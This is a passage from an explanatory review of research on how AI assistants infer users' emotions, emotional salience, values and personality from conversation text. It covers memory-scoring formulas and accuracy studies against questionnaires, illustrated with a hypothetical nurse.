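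Asking a large model about every possible emotion-cause pair is expensive over weeks of chat. In *Agent-Guided Evidence Acquisition for Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction*, Pan, Xia and Chan (2026) had a small model judge all the pairs, then used a much larger model for the roughly 10% closest to the small model's decision threshold. F1 rose from about 62 to 65 on English dialogues and from about 46 to 49 on Chinese ones. The larger model alone scored about 67 and 50.

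These programs look for the cause of an emotion in nearby messages. In the three datasets Feng and colleagues used for *Generation or Judgement?*, 87% to 94% of causes were in the emotional message itself or the four before it. When the cause was further back, the share found by the model that listed all pairs at once fell by 13 to 46 percentage points. Suppose the nurse snaps at the assistant over a formatting error two weeks after mentioning her mother. A program would probably identify the formatting error as the cause, even if the real cause was a phone call from home that she never mentioned.

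Aspect-level analysis instead gives a separate score to each thing a text mentions. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which programs scored the valence and arousal of each aspect from 1 to 9, with 5 as the midpoint. The nurse's message might yield a valence of 7 and an arousal of 6 for Toronto, 2 and 7 for the dishes, and 3 and 4 for her mother, so one message can update three topics.

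The contest measured error as the typical distance between the predicted point and the average of five human ratings:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(v_i - \hat{v}_i)^2 + (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2\right]}$$

The best entry had an error of 1.10 on English restaurant reviews and 1.47 on English posts about the environment. Kimi K2, a general-purpose model given only one example, had an error of 2.15 on the restaurant reviews.

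Feelings are easier to detect in restaurant reviews than in chats because reviewers usually name the dish and say what they thought of it. When a nurse writes "my mum's ill", the only descriptive word is about the mother's health, and the reader has to infer how the nurse feels. Yu and colleagues note that their labels record the feeling readers perceive, which can differ from the writer's. They advise caution in using such inferences to make decisions about individuals.

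### Following a mood over time

*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced ETrajEval, which tracks a simulated user's emotions through a conversation to test whether a model can lift a distressed user's mood and keep it up. GPT-4o plays the user for about 40 turns in each of 118 scenarios. During the conversation, GPT-4o is given zero, one or three upsetting events, such as being compared with more successful peers at a family gathering. The tested model is not told about these events and has to detect them from the user's later messages.

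Another model then rates how positive the user's mood is after each turn. The simplest measure is the average over the conversation. A second measure, emotional trajectory volatility, compares upward and downward moves:

$$\text{ETV} = \sum_{i<j} \omega(e_i)\,(e_j - e_i)\,(m_{ij} - m_{ji})$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_j$ are a lower and a higher mood, $m_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from the lower to the higher in one turn, $m_{ji}$ is the probability of the reverse, and $\omega$ gives more weight to recovery from very low moods. A high score is good, despite the score's name. With only two moods, 0 and 1, and a weight of 1, a user who recovers from the low mood 40% of the time and falls back from the high one 10% of the time scores 0.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is 0.

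Tan and colleagues tested 18 models with simulated users. Kimi K2 kept the users' average mood highest in English, at 49 out of 100, and DeepSeek-R1 did best in Chinese, at 45. Mistral 3.2 came last in both languages, at 34 in English and 28 in Chinese. Models built for role-play did no better than general ones. The simulated users returned to a neutral mood fairly quickly when there were no upsetting events, and each extra event slowed the recovery.

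Distraction was the strategy that improved mood fastest, which is a reason not to infer salience from changes in mood. If the assistant steers the nurse from her mother to her cover letter, her messages may become more cheerful within two turns, even though her mother matters to her as much as before. ETrajEval tracks mood without linking it to topics, so it can't distinguish a worry that has passed from one the user has stopped mentioning.

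*The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a shorter task, based on spoken dialogue. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote dialogues of three to five turns in which an event disrupts the speaker's initial emotion, and professional actors recorded them. The competing programs had to identify and summarise the emotional changes. Another model scored their answers, and the best team averaged 4.97, close to the maximum, compared with 2.62 for the baseline. The top teams did equally well on a companion task about the causes of the emotions.

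Scores this high suggest that current systems can follow an emotional change when a scriptwriter has made it clear. They are weaker evidence that systems can do so across three weeks of messages in which most of the feeling is incidental. Simulated users are common in this research. *EmoTrace*, a 2026 framework for psychological support, also used a model to play its help-seekers, although psychologists rated some of the conversations.

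*Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026) tested tracking with five live users. The robot follows a speaker's feelings through their words and facial expressions, and also takes account of the emotion it is displaying itself. Each person talked for five minutes with this robot and five with a version that received only the words. The full version's average rating was 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.75 for the words-only version, mostly because its responses felt more supportive. Participants thought the words-only version understood them slightly better, but five people are too few for any of these differences to mean much.

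Hryhoryeva and colleagues won a contest that used the most realistic data of the studies here. American service workers wrote short essays or lists of feeling words over two-week periods and rated their own valence and arousal each time. One task was to predict how the ratings would change by the next entry. The team's best system used only recent ratings and what it had learned about each person, without the text, and reached correlations of 0.68 for both valence and arousal. A simple model that used just the previous rating reached 0.62 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, and adding the text to that model reduced the correlations to 0.43 and 0.41.

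Some of this success comes from the scale itself, because someone at the bottom can only stay there or go up. Still, the result suggests that an assistant should remember a person's earlier moods and not rely only on their latest message. But an assistant seldom has the person's own ratings. When Hryhoryeva and colleagues gradually replaced real ratings with the model's own earlier readings, its accuracy at reading valence fell slightly, probably because its errors accumulated.

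### Combining the readings into a score for each topic

An assistant could use at least five signals to estimate how much a topic matters to someone emotionally. Intensity and recurrence are the easiest to calculate. The other three are plausible, but an assistant would need to test them on its own users before relying on them.

| Signal | Why it may indicate salience | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
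| Intensity | People feel strongly when much is at stake | Understatement, and the habits of people who write dramatically about everything |
| Recurrence | People keep mentioning what bothers them | Serious matters that come up once; small nuisances also recur daily |
| Length | People elaborate on what preoccupies them | The demands of the task, such as a two-page application letter |
| Returning to a topic unprompted | The person raises it when nothing in the task requires it | Topics that the task keeps bringing up anyway, and ones too painful to raise |
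| Avoidance | Cutting a subject short may mean that it hurts | The difference between pain, privacy and a lack of interest |

Suppose the assistant finds some feeling in 19 of the nurse's messages and rates its intensity from 0 to 5. It rates the twelve messages about her flatmate 2 each, the six about the job 1 each, and the one about her mother 5.

| Topic | Messages | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
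| Flatmate | 12 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Job | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Mother | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the assistant adds up the readings, the flatmate ranks first by a wide margin and the mother ranks last. If it takes the mean or the maximum, the mother ranks first. The readings are the same in each case, so choosing a formula means judging what matters. Adding treats twelve irritations as worse than one serious worry, while taking the maximum implies that no number of irritations could outweigh that worry.

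A compromise is to raise each reading to a power before adding:

$$S = \sum_{i} I_i^{\,p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary sum. With $p = 2$ the flatmate scores 48 and the mother 25. The mother overtakes the flatmate at about $p = 2.7$, and with $p = 3$ she leads by 125 to 96. The exponent determines how much more an intense message counts than a mild one. One message at intensity 5 is worth 2.5 messages at intensity 2 when $p = 1$, but almost 16 when $p = 3$. The nurse may well have a view on how much more it should count, but her messages contain no evidence of it.

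Each formula also has practical weaknesses. The sum depends on how the program divides the conversation into topics. If it splits the messages about the flatmate into dishes, music and lost sleep, with four messages each, his total of 24 becomes three totals of 8. The sum also counts repeated complaints about one bad night as separate problems. If the twelve messages came from three bad nights and the assistant counted each night once, the flatmate would score 6, only one point more than the mother's 5.

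The maximum is very sensitive to misreadings. If a classifier wrongly gives a 5 to one message in twenty, the chance that at least one of the twelve flatmate messages gets a false 5 is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. A topic can therefore rank first just because she mentions it often, which taking the maximum was supposed to prevent.

The mean has the opposite problem, as it puts the mother first on the strength of a single reading. The assistant can make it more cautious by adding $k$ imaginary messages at a typical intensity, here 1:

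$$\bar{S} = \frac{k + \sum_i I_i}{k + n}$$

where $n$ is the number of real messages. With $k = 3$ the mother scores 2.0 and the flatmate 1.8. Above $k = 4.5$ the flatmate takes the lead. A cautious assistant would thus rank her mother below the flatmate until she mentioned her again, and she may be avoiding exactly that.

All of this assumes that the assistant rated the message about her mother at 5. The wording is flat, so the assistant has to base that rating on general knowledge of what a parent's illness usually means. A classifier that went by the wording might rate the message at 1, and then her mother would not rank first under any of these formulas. Keeping the count, typical intensity and peak intensity for each topic seems more useful than combining them into one number. The record "one mention, possibly very serious, dropped at once" preserves uncertainty that a score of 5 hides.

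### How salience decides what an assistant remembers

An assistant with months of messages can put only some of them in front of the model when it writes a reply. Many memory systems build on Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues in which 25 characters controlled by a language model lived in a virtual town. To decide which memories a character should recall, the program added three quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

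$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

A memory's recency score fell by 0.5% for every hour since the program last retrieved it. The language model rated the memory's importance from 1 to 10 when it stored the memory, with making the bed at the low end and a break-up at the high end. Relevance measured how similar in meaning the memory was to the current situation.

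Suppose the nurse asks whether to accept a start date in March. Yesterday's complaint about the dishes might score 0.89 for recency, 0.2 for importance and 0.3 for relevance, a total of 1.39. Her three-week-old remark about her mother might score 0.08, 0.8 and 0.4, a total of 1.28. The complaint ranks higher, although it is less important and less relevant. Retrieving it also resets its recency, which gives it an advantage the next time.

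Some newer systems treat emotion as a separate factor in deciding what to keep. *Artificial Emotion*, a 2025 survey, describes designs that store emotionally salient events in a memory that fades slowly and let the rest fade quickly. *ZifaMem* (2026), a memory system for AI companions, moves a session's summary into long-term memory if its importance reaches 0.5 or if the session contained an emotional peak. The emotional-peak rule works like the maximum in the nurse's table, so one mention of her mother would be enough if the system recognised it as a peak.

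Other systems use emotion when they search memories. *Persode* (2025), a journaling assistant, scores memories by emotional intensity, relevance, and how often it has recalled them. *PsychoAgent* (2026) first selects the 30 memories closest in meaning to the present situation, then keeps the 10 most salient of those. Selecting by meaning first keeps out intense but unrelated memories. When the nurse asked about March, the memory of her mother's illness could rank above the memory of the dishes because of its salience, but only if it was among the 30.

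The robot memory that Aschenbrenner and colleagues built shows how easily such a design can go wrong. It adds the following strength to 50 times a memory's similarity to the conversation:

$$S = \left(3F_{\text{time}} + 2F_{\text{access}} + 1.5F_{\text{recency}}\right)\left(1 + 0.5\,I\right)$$

$F_{\text{time}}$ falls from 1 to 0 over the ten days after the robot stores a memory, and $F_{\text{recency}}$ falls from 1 to 0 over the 20 days after the robot last used it. $F_{\text{access}}$ grows with the number of uses and is 0 for a memory never retrieved. The emotional intensity $I$ only multiplies these terms, so after three weeks an unused memory of the mother's illness would have a strength of 0 however intense it was. A day-old complaint about the flatmate that the robot had retrieved five times would have a strength of about 11 if its intensity were 0.85, equivalent to an extra 0.22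 of similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

A third approach is to store emotional content separately. *ETAMem* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks each message into separate facts and sorts them by sentiment. Positive and negative facts go into an "affect" store, organised by a model trained on GoEmotions, and neutral facts go into an "event" store. A third store indexes everything by date. The system answered 84.7% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, compared with 75.3% for the best rival. With a different language model, it scored 80.8% using all three stores, 77.7% using only the date store and 56.2% using only the affect store.

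The affect store did badly on its own partly because it holds only some of the facts. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting can miss preferences and attitudes that people express in neutral words. For example, "My mum's ill" could easily be stored as an event, just as the date of an interview would be.

There is little evidence from real users. ETAMem's results come from benchmarks, which mostly test whether a system can answer questions about the past. Recalling the right memory without being asked appears to be harder. In *ENPMR-Bench* (2026), models had to choose the memory that best fitted a person's emotional need, and the best score was 0.53 out of 1, even with a short list of relevant memories.

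Aschenbrenner and colleagues showed 43 participants, mostly students, videos of their robot responding with and without memories of the participants' preferences. Participants rated the robot more sociable with memory (4.40 against 3.77 out of 7) and no more disturbing. But no version of the robot had memory without the emotional weighting, so the study can't show whether the weighting helped. The memories were also of things like comfort foods and hobbies, and participants might have reacted differently if the robot had brought up a sick parent.

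A high salience score is a reason to keep a memory available, but not necessarily to mention it. The robot's model is instructed to treat the memories it retrieves as optional background. An assistant could treat what it remembers about the nurse's mother the same way. It could check how easily the nurse could fly home before recommending a start date, and leave it to the nurse to bring up her mother again.

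## How accurate are the values a model infers?

Researchers usually check an inferred profile against self-report, meaning people's own answers to a questionnaire about their values. Suppose the nurse filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), and a model that had read her three weeks of messages filled it in on her behalf. The closer the model's answers were to hers, the more accurate the inference would be, provided that her own answers were accurate.

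### A month of chat compared with a questionnaire

Yun and colleagues ran this test with 20 people. Each answered the PVQ and chatted with a bot called Day, usually over eight or nine short sessions. They sent 159 messages over 24 days on average, though some finished within about a week and one took 52 days. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and played a curious friend who insisted it was human. Its basic instructions didn't mention values, but before each session another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the earlier messages and planned how to get the person to share more. The conversations therefore probably revealed more than ordinary requests to an assistant would.

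The researchers first showed participants a map of what they had talked about. A model had extracted 2,207 topics from the chats, about 110 per person, sorted them into areas of life and scored the sentiment of each. Topics about people and lifestyle made up 45% and culture 6%. Of the leisure topics, 87% were positive, while 36% of work topics were negative. Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that their map was accurate, but a map of topics mostly shows what came up in the chats. One woman said that if she kept talking about her job, the model would base its whole impression of her on one part of her life.

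Next, a model answered five questions in each participant's place. One was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and the other three were questions the participant had written for vetting new friends. Participants rated four unlabelled answers to each question from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). On their own three questions, answers based on a month of chats averaged 4.83. Answers based only on the participant's 19 PVQ scores, which came from a short survey, did nearly as well, averaging 4.62. Answers based on random values averaged 3.70, and answers from a deliberately opposite persona averaged 2.27. The ratings reflect style as well as values, because an answer can seem right only because it copies how the participant types.

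In the last and most direct test, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chats and predicted how the participant would rate each of the 57 portraits, giving a confidence level and supporting evidence for each prediction. Its predictions exactly matched the participant's ratings 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two ratings picked at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Across the values, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the participants' scores was about 0.58.

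Yun and colleagues also calculated kappa for each value. Kappa measures agreement after removing what chance would produce, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their version penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between the model's rating and the person's. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the same average when the model's ratings are paired with people at random. These are the results for some of the best and worst values:

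| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Caring | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Power through resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Societal security | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Self-direction in thought shows why kappa is useful. The model was within one point of the participant's rating three-quarters of the time, yet its kappa was almost zero. This can happen when nearly everyone gives a value a similar rating. If every participant answered 4, 5 or 6, a model that always answered 5 would never be off by more than a point, but it couldn't tell participants apart. Humility's place at the top is surprising because it was among the hardest values to detect in single sentences. Someone's tone over a month may reveal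 humility better than any one remark, though with 20 people the result could also be luck.

The correlation of 0.58 needs similar caution, because people's priorities are so alike that a guess about the average person would also correlate with most individuals. Suppose the nurse ranks five values in the order caring, self-direction in action, achievement, personal security and power over people. A model that has read her chats puts self-direction first, achievement second and caring third, and gets the last two right. With $d$ as the difference between the two ranks of a value and $n$ as the number of values, the rank correlation is

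$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.70$$

The model has missed what matters most to her, even though its score looks respectable. A guess made without reading her messages that only swapped achievement with personal security would score 0.90. Yun and colleagues asked participants to compare their own chart, the model's chart and inverted versions of both. They didn't include a chart of the average participant, so the study can't show how much of the 0.58 came from reading the chats.

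### Silence, overreading and persuasive explanations

The model's most instructive mistake was to infer that people didn't care about things they hadn't discussed. One man rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. He had never discussed it with Day, and the model gave it a 2 on the grounds that it was "not really something I think about". Another man rated caring for nature 6, and the model again gave a 2. He had talked about meditation and was surprised that the model didn't connect it with caring for nature.

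Silence is strong evidence against a value only if people who hold it would probably have mentioned it. Suppose 10% of people who prize national security would bring it up with a chatbot within a month, and 2% of other people would. Silence then multiplies the odds that someone prizes it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. A model that started at 50% should drop to 48%, which is too small a change to justify answering 2. The nurse has never mentioned nature either, but had little reason to while asking for help with a cover letter.

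The model could sometimes accurately rate values that a participant had not discussed. A third participant had not mentioned national security, but the model gave it a 5, the same as his own rating, citing his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his growing interest in law school. He thought the conclusion was fair, though he would have considered those things unrelated. Combining small clues also led the model to read far too much into them. It gave one man a 2 for the importance of being wealthy, and its evidence included a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch. He had given himself a 5 and found the connection "super forced".

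The model made other errors by mistaking the kind or strength of a feeling. One woman had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model rated her 6 for wanting never to be shamed, with a stated confidence of 95%. She had rated herself 3, and explained that she doesn't much care what other people think of her. The model had confused private embarrassment with concern for reputation, which may partly explain its poor results on the value "face". It also rated a man who enjoyed provoking the bot 5 for wanting power over people, while he had rated himself 2.

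Overall, the model overstated self-direction and understated tradition and power. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered a 40-item version of the questionnaire for themselves and also put self-direction high and power and tradition low. When a model has little evidence about a user, it may default to something like its own answers. This is only a suspicion, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Yun and colleagues used, was the least typical of the ten. If it is right, an assistant would be least accurate about users whose values differ most from the model's defaults, such as a nurse from a devout family who never mentions religion.

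Participants also compared their own PVQ chart with the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought their own chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's. One of the five had misread several survey questions, and another said that Korean respondents like her tend to choose the middle of the scale. The model's chart was based on their chats instead, which corrected for both problems.

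However, some participants also accepted claims in the model's explanations that they perhaps should not have. The man who cared about national security began to agree that he never thinks about it, although the only evidence was that he hadn't talked about it. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. It makes a user's approval weak evidence that a profile is accurate. If an assistant quotes the nurse's own letters to explain why it thinks she is ambitious, it might convince her whether or not it is true. Asking her to rate herself before she sees the explanation would at least preserve her independent answer.

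By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. That figure measures how convincing they found the demonstration, and Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived accuracy from actual accuracy. They also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses apparent understanding to influence people.

These results come from a convenience sample of 20 people, recruited through the researchers' own networks. The participants were 23 years old on average, comfortable with technology and often in the middle of a move, a degree or a first job. Few may have held strongly traditional values, which the model tended to miss. With so few participants, the values the model inferred best and worst could easily change if the study were repeated. The errors are more informative than the averages, because a developer can check any system for them.

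### Why a model can match the crowd and miss the reader

Some inaccuracy begins with the text itself, because readers disagree about which values it expresses. The raters who gave Epstein and colleagues their 32,370 annotations disagreed even though they had all completed a training exercise and passed a short test on the meaning of the values. These are the average rank correlations between one person's ratings of a post and other ratings of the same post:

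| One person compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra training | 0.17 |
| Another person | 0.20 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on high-consensus posts | 0.29 |
| The trained model, calibrated to that person | 0.33 |

The measure makes agreement look worse than it is. Most posts express few values, so most of the 19 ratings are zero. If two raters each see one value in a post but choose different ones, their correlation is slightly negative, although they agree that the other 17 are absent. The calculation also leaves out any pair in which either rater saw no values, even if both saw none. The figures are better for comparing methods than for judging any method alone.

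The last row of the table comes from a method for adjusting the model to each reader. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts for all 19 values. Epstein and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how the raters differed. Twenty-five patterns accounted for 86% of the disagreement, and the researchers chose one question to represent each. In the main study, every participant answered these 25 questions. A separate statistical model for each value then combined a person's answers with GPT-4o's predictions to estimate how that person would rate a new post for that value.

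Calibration changed the predictions most for humility, caring and dependability, the values on which individual readers differed most from the consensus. Training on the crowd's answers had raised the correlation by 0.13 and calibration raised it by a further 0.04, so most of the improvement came from learning how people in general read posts rather than how one person does. The method predicts which values someone sees in a stranger's post, not what that person values. An assistant might still use a similar method to learn what the nurse means by "humble" before it applies the word to her.

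The low figure for GPT-4o with no extra training seems to conflict with *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, where the same model came closer to the consensus than a single human rater did. By average absolute error, people were closer only for stimulation, hedonism and achievement.

Both findings can hold because a consensus is easier to predict than a person. Suppose four readers rate how strongly a post expresses caring, and they answer 0, 0, 4 and 6. Their average is 2.5. A model that answers 2 misses the average by only half a point, and each reader misses the average of the other three by at least 2. But nobody answered 2, and the model is off by at least 2 points for every reader. More generally, if $m$ is the model's rating, $\mu$ the average reader's and $\sigma^2$ the variance among readers, then the model's expected squared error for a randomly chosen reader is

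$$\mathbb{E}\left[(m - r_i)^2\right] = (m-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $r_i$ is that reader's rating. A better general-purpose model can reduce the first term to zero, but it can't reduce the second without information about the individual reader.

The studies also measured accuracy differently. When most ratings are zero, a model can achieve a low absolute error by predicting ratings near zero, while a rank correlation measures whether it puts the values in a post in the right order. The prompts differed too. GPT-4o's prompt in the ranking study included two worked examples and any images in the post. A developer who reads that a model "beats human annotators" should check which annotators it was compared with and on what task.

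People disagree about the main value in a text even when the text is easy. Chetvergov and colleagues used only texts on which two models had already agreed, but when two people independently chose the main value of each, they picked the same one just 62% of the time. When the 20 models in the study made mistakes, they confused neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle 51% of the time, twice the share expected by chance, and opposite values only 6% of the time. A broad conclusion, such as that the nurse leans toward openness to change, is therefore safer than a precise one about novelty or pleasure.

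Different models make different mistakes, so comparing a user's inferred values over time is not entirely safe. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the texts about universalism as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B mistook pleasure for novelty in 71% of cases, while Granite-3.3-8B mistook novelty for pleasure in 66%. If a company changed the model behind its assistant, a user's profile could shift from one value to another even though the user hadn't changed. The company could detect this by running the user's old messages through the new model before comparing them with recent ones.

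### What personality tests add

Studies of personality are a useful comparison because psychologists measure personality in much the same way as values, and some of these studies have tested far larger groups. They commonly use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Traits describe how a person tends to think, feel and behave, while values describe what they consider important. A model has to infer both from indirect evidence.

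Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, collected 555 interviews with American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. Participants filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire in the same session. Three models read the transcripts and predicted the answers. The highest correlation between predicted and actual answers for any item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". For "is outgoing, sociable", the correlations were negative for all three models. Among the five broad traits, the highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't improve accuracy.

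The predictions were nevertheless very repeatable. When Zhu and colleagues ran a model three times on the same transcripts, agreement between the runs was at least 0.81 for every trait and reached 1, or perfect agreement, for conscientiousness. Repeatability is a form of reliability, but the low correlations show that the predictions had little validity, which is the degree to which they measure what they are meant to measure. If an assistant produces the same profile of the nurse every time it reads her messages, a developer still learns almost nothing about whether the profile is true.

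Longer transcripts helped only up to a point. With about 100 tokens of text, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, they rose to about 0.22 for the most accurately inferred traits, but the full transcript did no better. More conversation of the same kind may therefore improve accuracy less than a designer would expect.

Guided conversations have produced stronger results. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait. A typical opening question was whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second model scored all the transcripts together. Its scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 for agreeableness, between 0.42 and 0.46 for conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, and 0.58 for extraversion.

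The difference is probably mainly because the bot's questions drew evidence about every trait from every participant, so the scoring model seldom had to interpret a lack of evidence. The question about calling a friend is close to an item on an extraversion questionnaire, and its answer needs little inference. The Personal Values Dictionary's correlations were also higher on essays in which people described their values than on Facebook updates. Matšenas and colleagues cite intermediate results for other kinds of text, including correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 from Facebook posts and an average of 0.37 from answers to open-ended job interview questions.

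The questionnaires also differed in length. Ten questions per trait measure a person more precisely than two, so a good inference is more likely to show up as a high correlation. All the participants completed the questionnaire after the conversations, which may have led them to answer consistently with what they had just told the bot. And with only 33 people, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

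Participants rated both sets of results about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, even though the two methods gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. As with the value charts, a profile can feel accurate to people even when another matches their self-reports more closely.

### Preferences that people only imply

An assistant also has to find the relevant evidence among months of other requests. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called RealPref, which has 100 synthetic users. Each user has ten preferences, plus three more that follow from those ten. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics might also want natural cleaning products.

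Each of the ten preferences appears in four versions. The user states it outright, mentions it while discussing another topic, implies it through tone or metaphor, or reveals it gradually by describing experiences in several separate conversations. The nurse's feelings about moving abroad would fit the fourth version if she praised Toronto one week, asked about flight times the next and later described a bad weekend away from home. Guo and colleagues then added unrelated conversations, so that the history varied in length from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens, and asked the model for advice that the preference should affect.

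Performance fell as the preferences became less explicit and the history grew longer. At the same total length, models did worse when the unrelated chat came after the evidence than when it came between pieces of evidence, so an old hint is harder to use than a recent one. Preferences that a model had to infer from other preferences were harder still. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best on open-ended questions but lost the most as the task became harder. Most other models changed less, perhaps because they rarely used the preferences to begin with.

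In some of these failures, the model had inferred the information but did not use it. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences improved the results, and on the longest histories, retrieving the five most relevant exchanges helped even more. Similarly, if the assistant recommends a March start to the nurse without mentioning her mother, it may have failed to infer what matters to her, or it may have inferred this correctly and not applied it.

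Models also scored much higher on multiple-choice questions than on true-or-false versions of the same items, possibly because the right option often stood out from the others. In a real conversation, a model doesn't have four options to compare. The people in RealPref are synthetic, and the generated conversations were meant to convey the cause of each preference. Real users may write "but anyway" and change the subject without explaining why they prefer something. Guo and colleagues ran each test once and used another model to grade the open-ended answers.

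### How far newer models could help

Most of the models in these studies are older than the ones in today's assistants:

| Study | Models tested | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro for the PVQ; Claude Sonnet 4 for the chats | The person's own PVQ answers |
| Epstein and colleagues | GPT-4o | Readers' ratings of posts |
| *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* | GPT-4o | The average of readers' ratings |
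| Chetvergov and colleagues | 20 models, including Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-27B | Labels on which two models agreed |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 | A ten-item personality questionnaire |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A 50-item personality questionnaire |
| Guo and colleagues | Seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Preferences written for synthetic users |

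Better models should make fewer mistakes like the kebab one and be better at telling universalism from benevolence. The models Chetvergov and colleagues tested differed widely in accuracy, so the choice of model matters a great deal. But newer models aren't always better. On RealPref's open-ended questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) scored lower than GPT-5 (2025).

A stronger model could also recognise that it has no evidence about national security and decline to guess, but it could not find out what the person thinks, because that information isn't in the chats. The correlations from 2025 are therefore a poor forecast of how current models would score, but any model that only reads what people happen to write will be limited by what they leave out.

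### Is self-report a fair yardstick?

A questionnaire is an imperfect measure too, and its errors lower the apparent accuracy of any model compared with it. Under the standard assumption that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the correlation a researcher observes is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{model}} \times R_{\text{self}}}$$

where $R_{\text{model}}$ and $R_{\text{self}}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. In the study by Yun and colleagues, Cronbach's alpha for the participants' own answers was only 0.18 for self-direction in thought. If alpha is a fair estimate of reliability, even a model that knew exactly how much each participant valued independent thinking would reach a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.18} = 0.42$. The model's near-zero kappa on that value may therefore say as much about the questionnaire as about the model.

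This defence doesn't work for every value. Alpha was 0.78 for face, which allows a correlation of up to 0.88, but the model still did badly. On power through resources, participants' answers were reasonably consistent, with an alpha of 0.60, while the model's had an alpha of -0.12. The model's answers made sensible distinctions between having the power that money brings, being wealthy and showing off wealth, but people who endorsed one tended to endorse the others.

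People may also describe who they would like to be. Yun and colleagues asked participants to answer as they are, but one participant thought that people use surveys to make themselves feel better. He said he had explained his choice of a PhD to himself in one way, while his wish to be rich showed in the chats. He thought the model sometimes captured his real position better than his own answers did. He may be right, but he said this after reading the model's explanations, and he had also talked himself out of caring about national security.

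An aspirational answer may also reflect a real value. If the nurse rates caring for her family 6 while applying for jobs overseas, she may be deceiving herself, but she may equally be reporting a standard she wants to live by and feels she is falling short of. That would be a second-order preference, and an assistant that replaced it with whatever her behaviour suggested would lose something she might consider more truly her own than the behaviour.

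*Knowing But Not Doing* compares what people say they value with what they choose. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read real dilemmas from Reddit and chose among four actions, each written to express a different value. Among the 47 people who passed the attention checks, the correlation between stated values and choices was 0.41. This correlation appears to be based on group averages for ten values, so it is very uncertain and doesn't show how consistent any one person was.

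The choices were also hypothetical and not very stable. When the same dilemma came up again with the options in a different order, participants made the same choice 69% of the time. Real choices are stronger evidence of values, but they also depend on money, habit and what is available. The nurse, for example, may stay in her current job because she was turned down in Toronto.

Matšenas and colleagues call validation against self-report inherently circular, because nobody can observe a person's true personality directly. The same is true of values, but researchers can at least use several measures with different weaknesses. They could ask the nurse to repeat the PVQ a month later, to see how consistent her answers are, and ask a close friend to fill it in for her. If the friend and the model both rate caring much higher than she does, that would be some reason to doubt her answer as well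 as the model's.

An assistant could also record a prediction before she makes a decision, such as whether she will ask the hospital for a later start date, and compare it with what she does. One prediction would prove little, but a dozen would show whether the profile predicts her decisions better than a guess about nurses in general. Because each prediction is recorded beforehand, the assistant couldn't improve its score by explaining her decisions afterwards.

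## How accurately can emotion be read from text?

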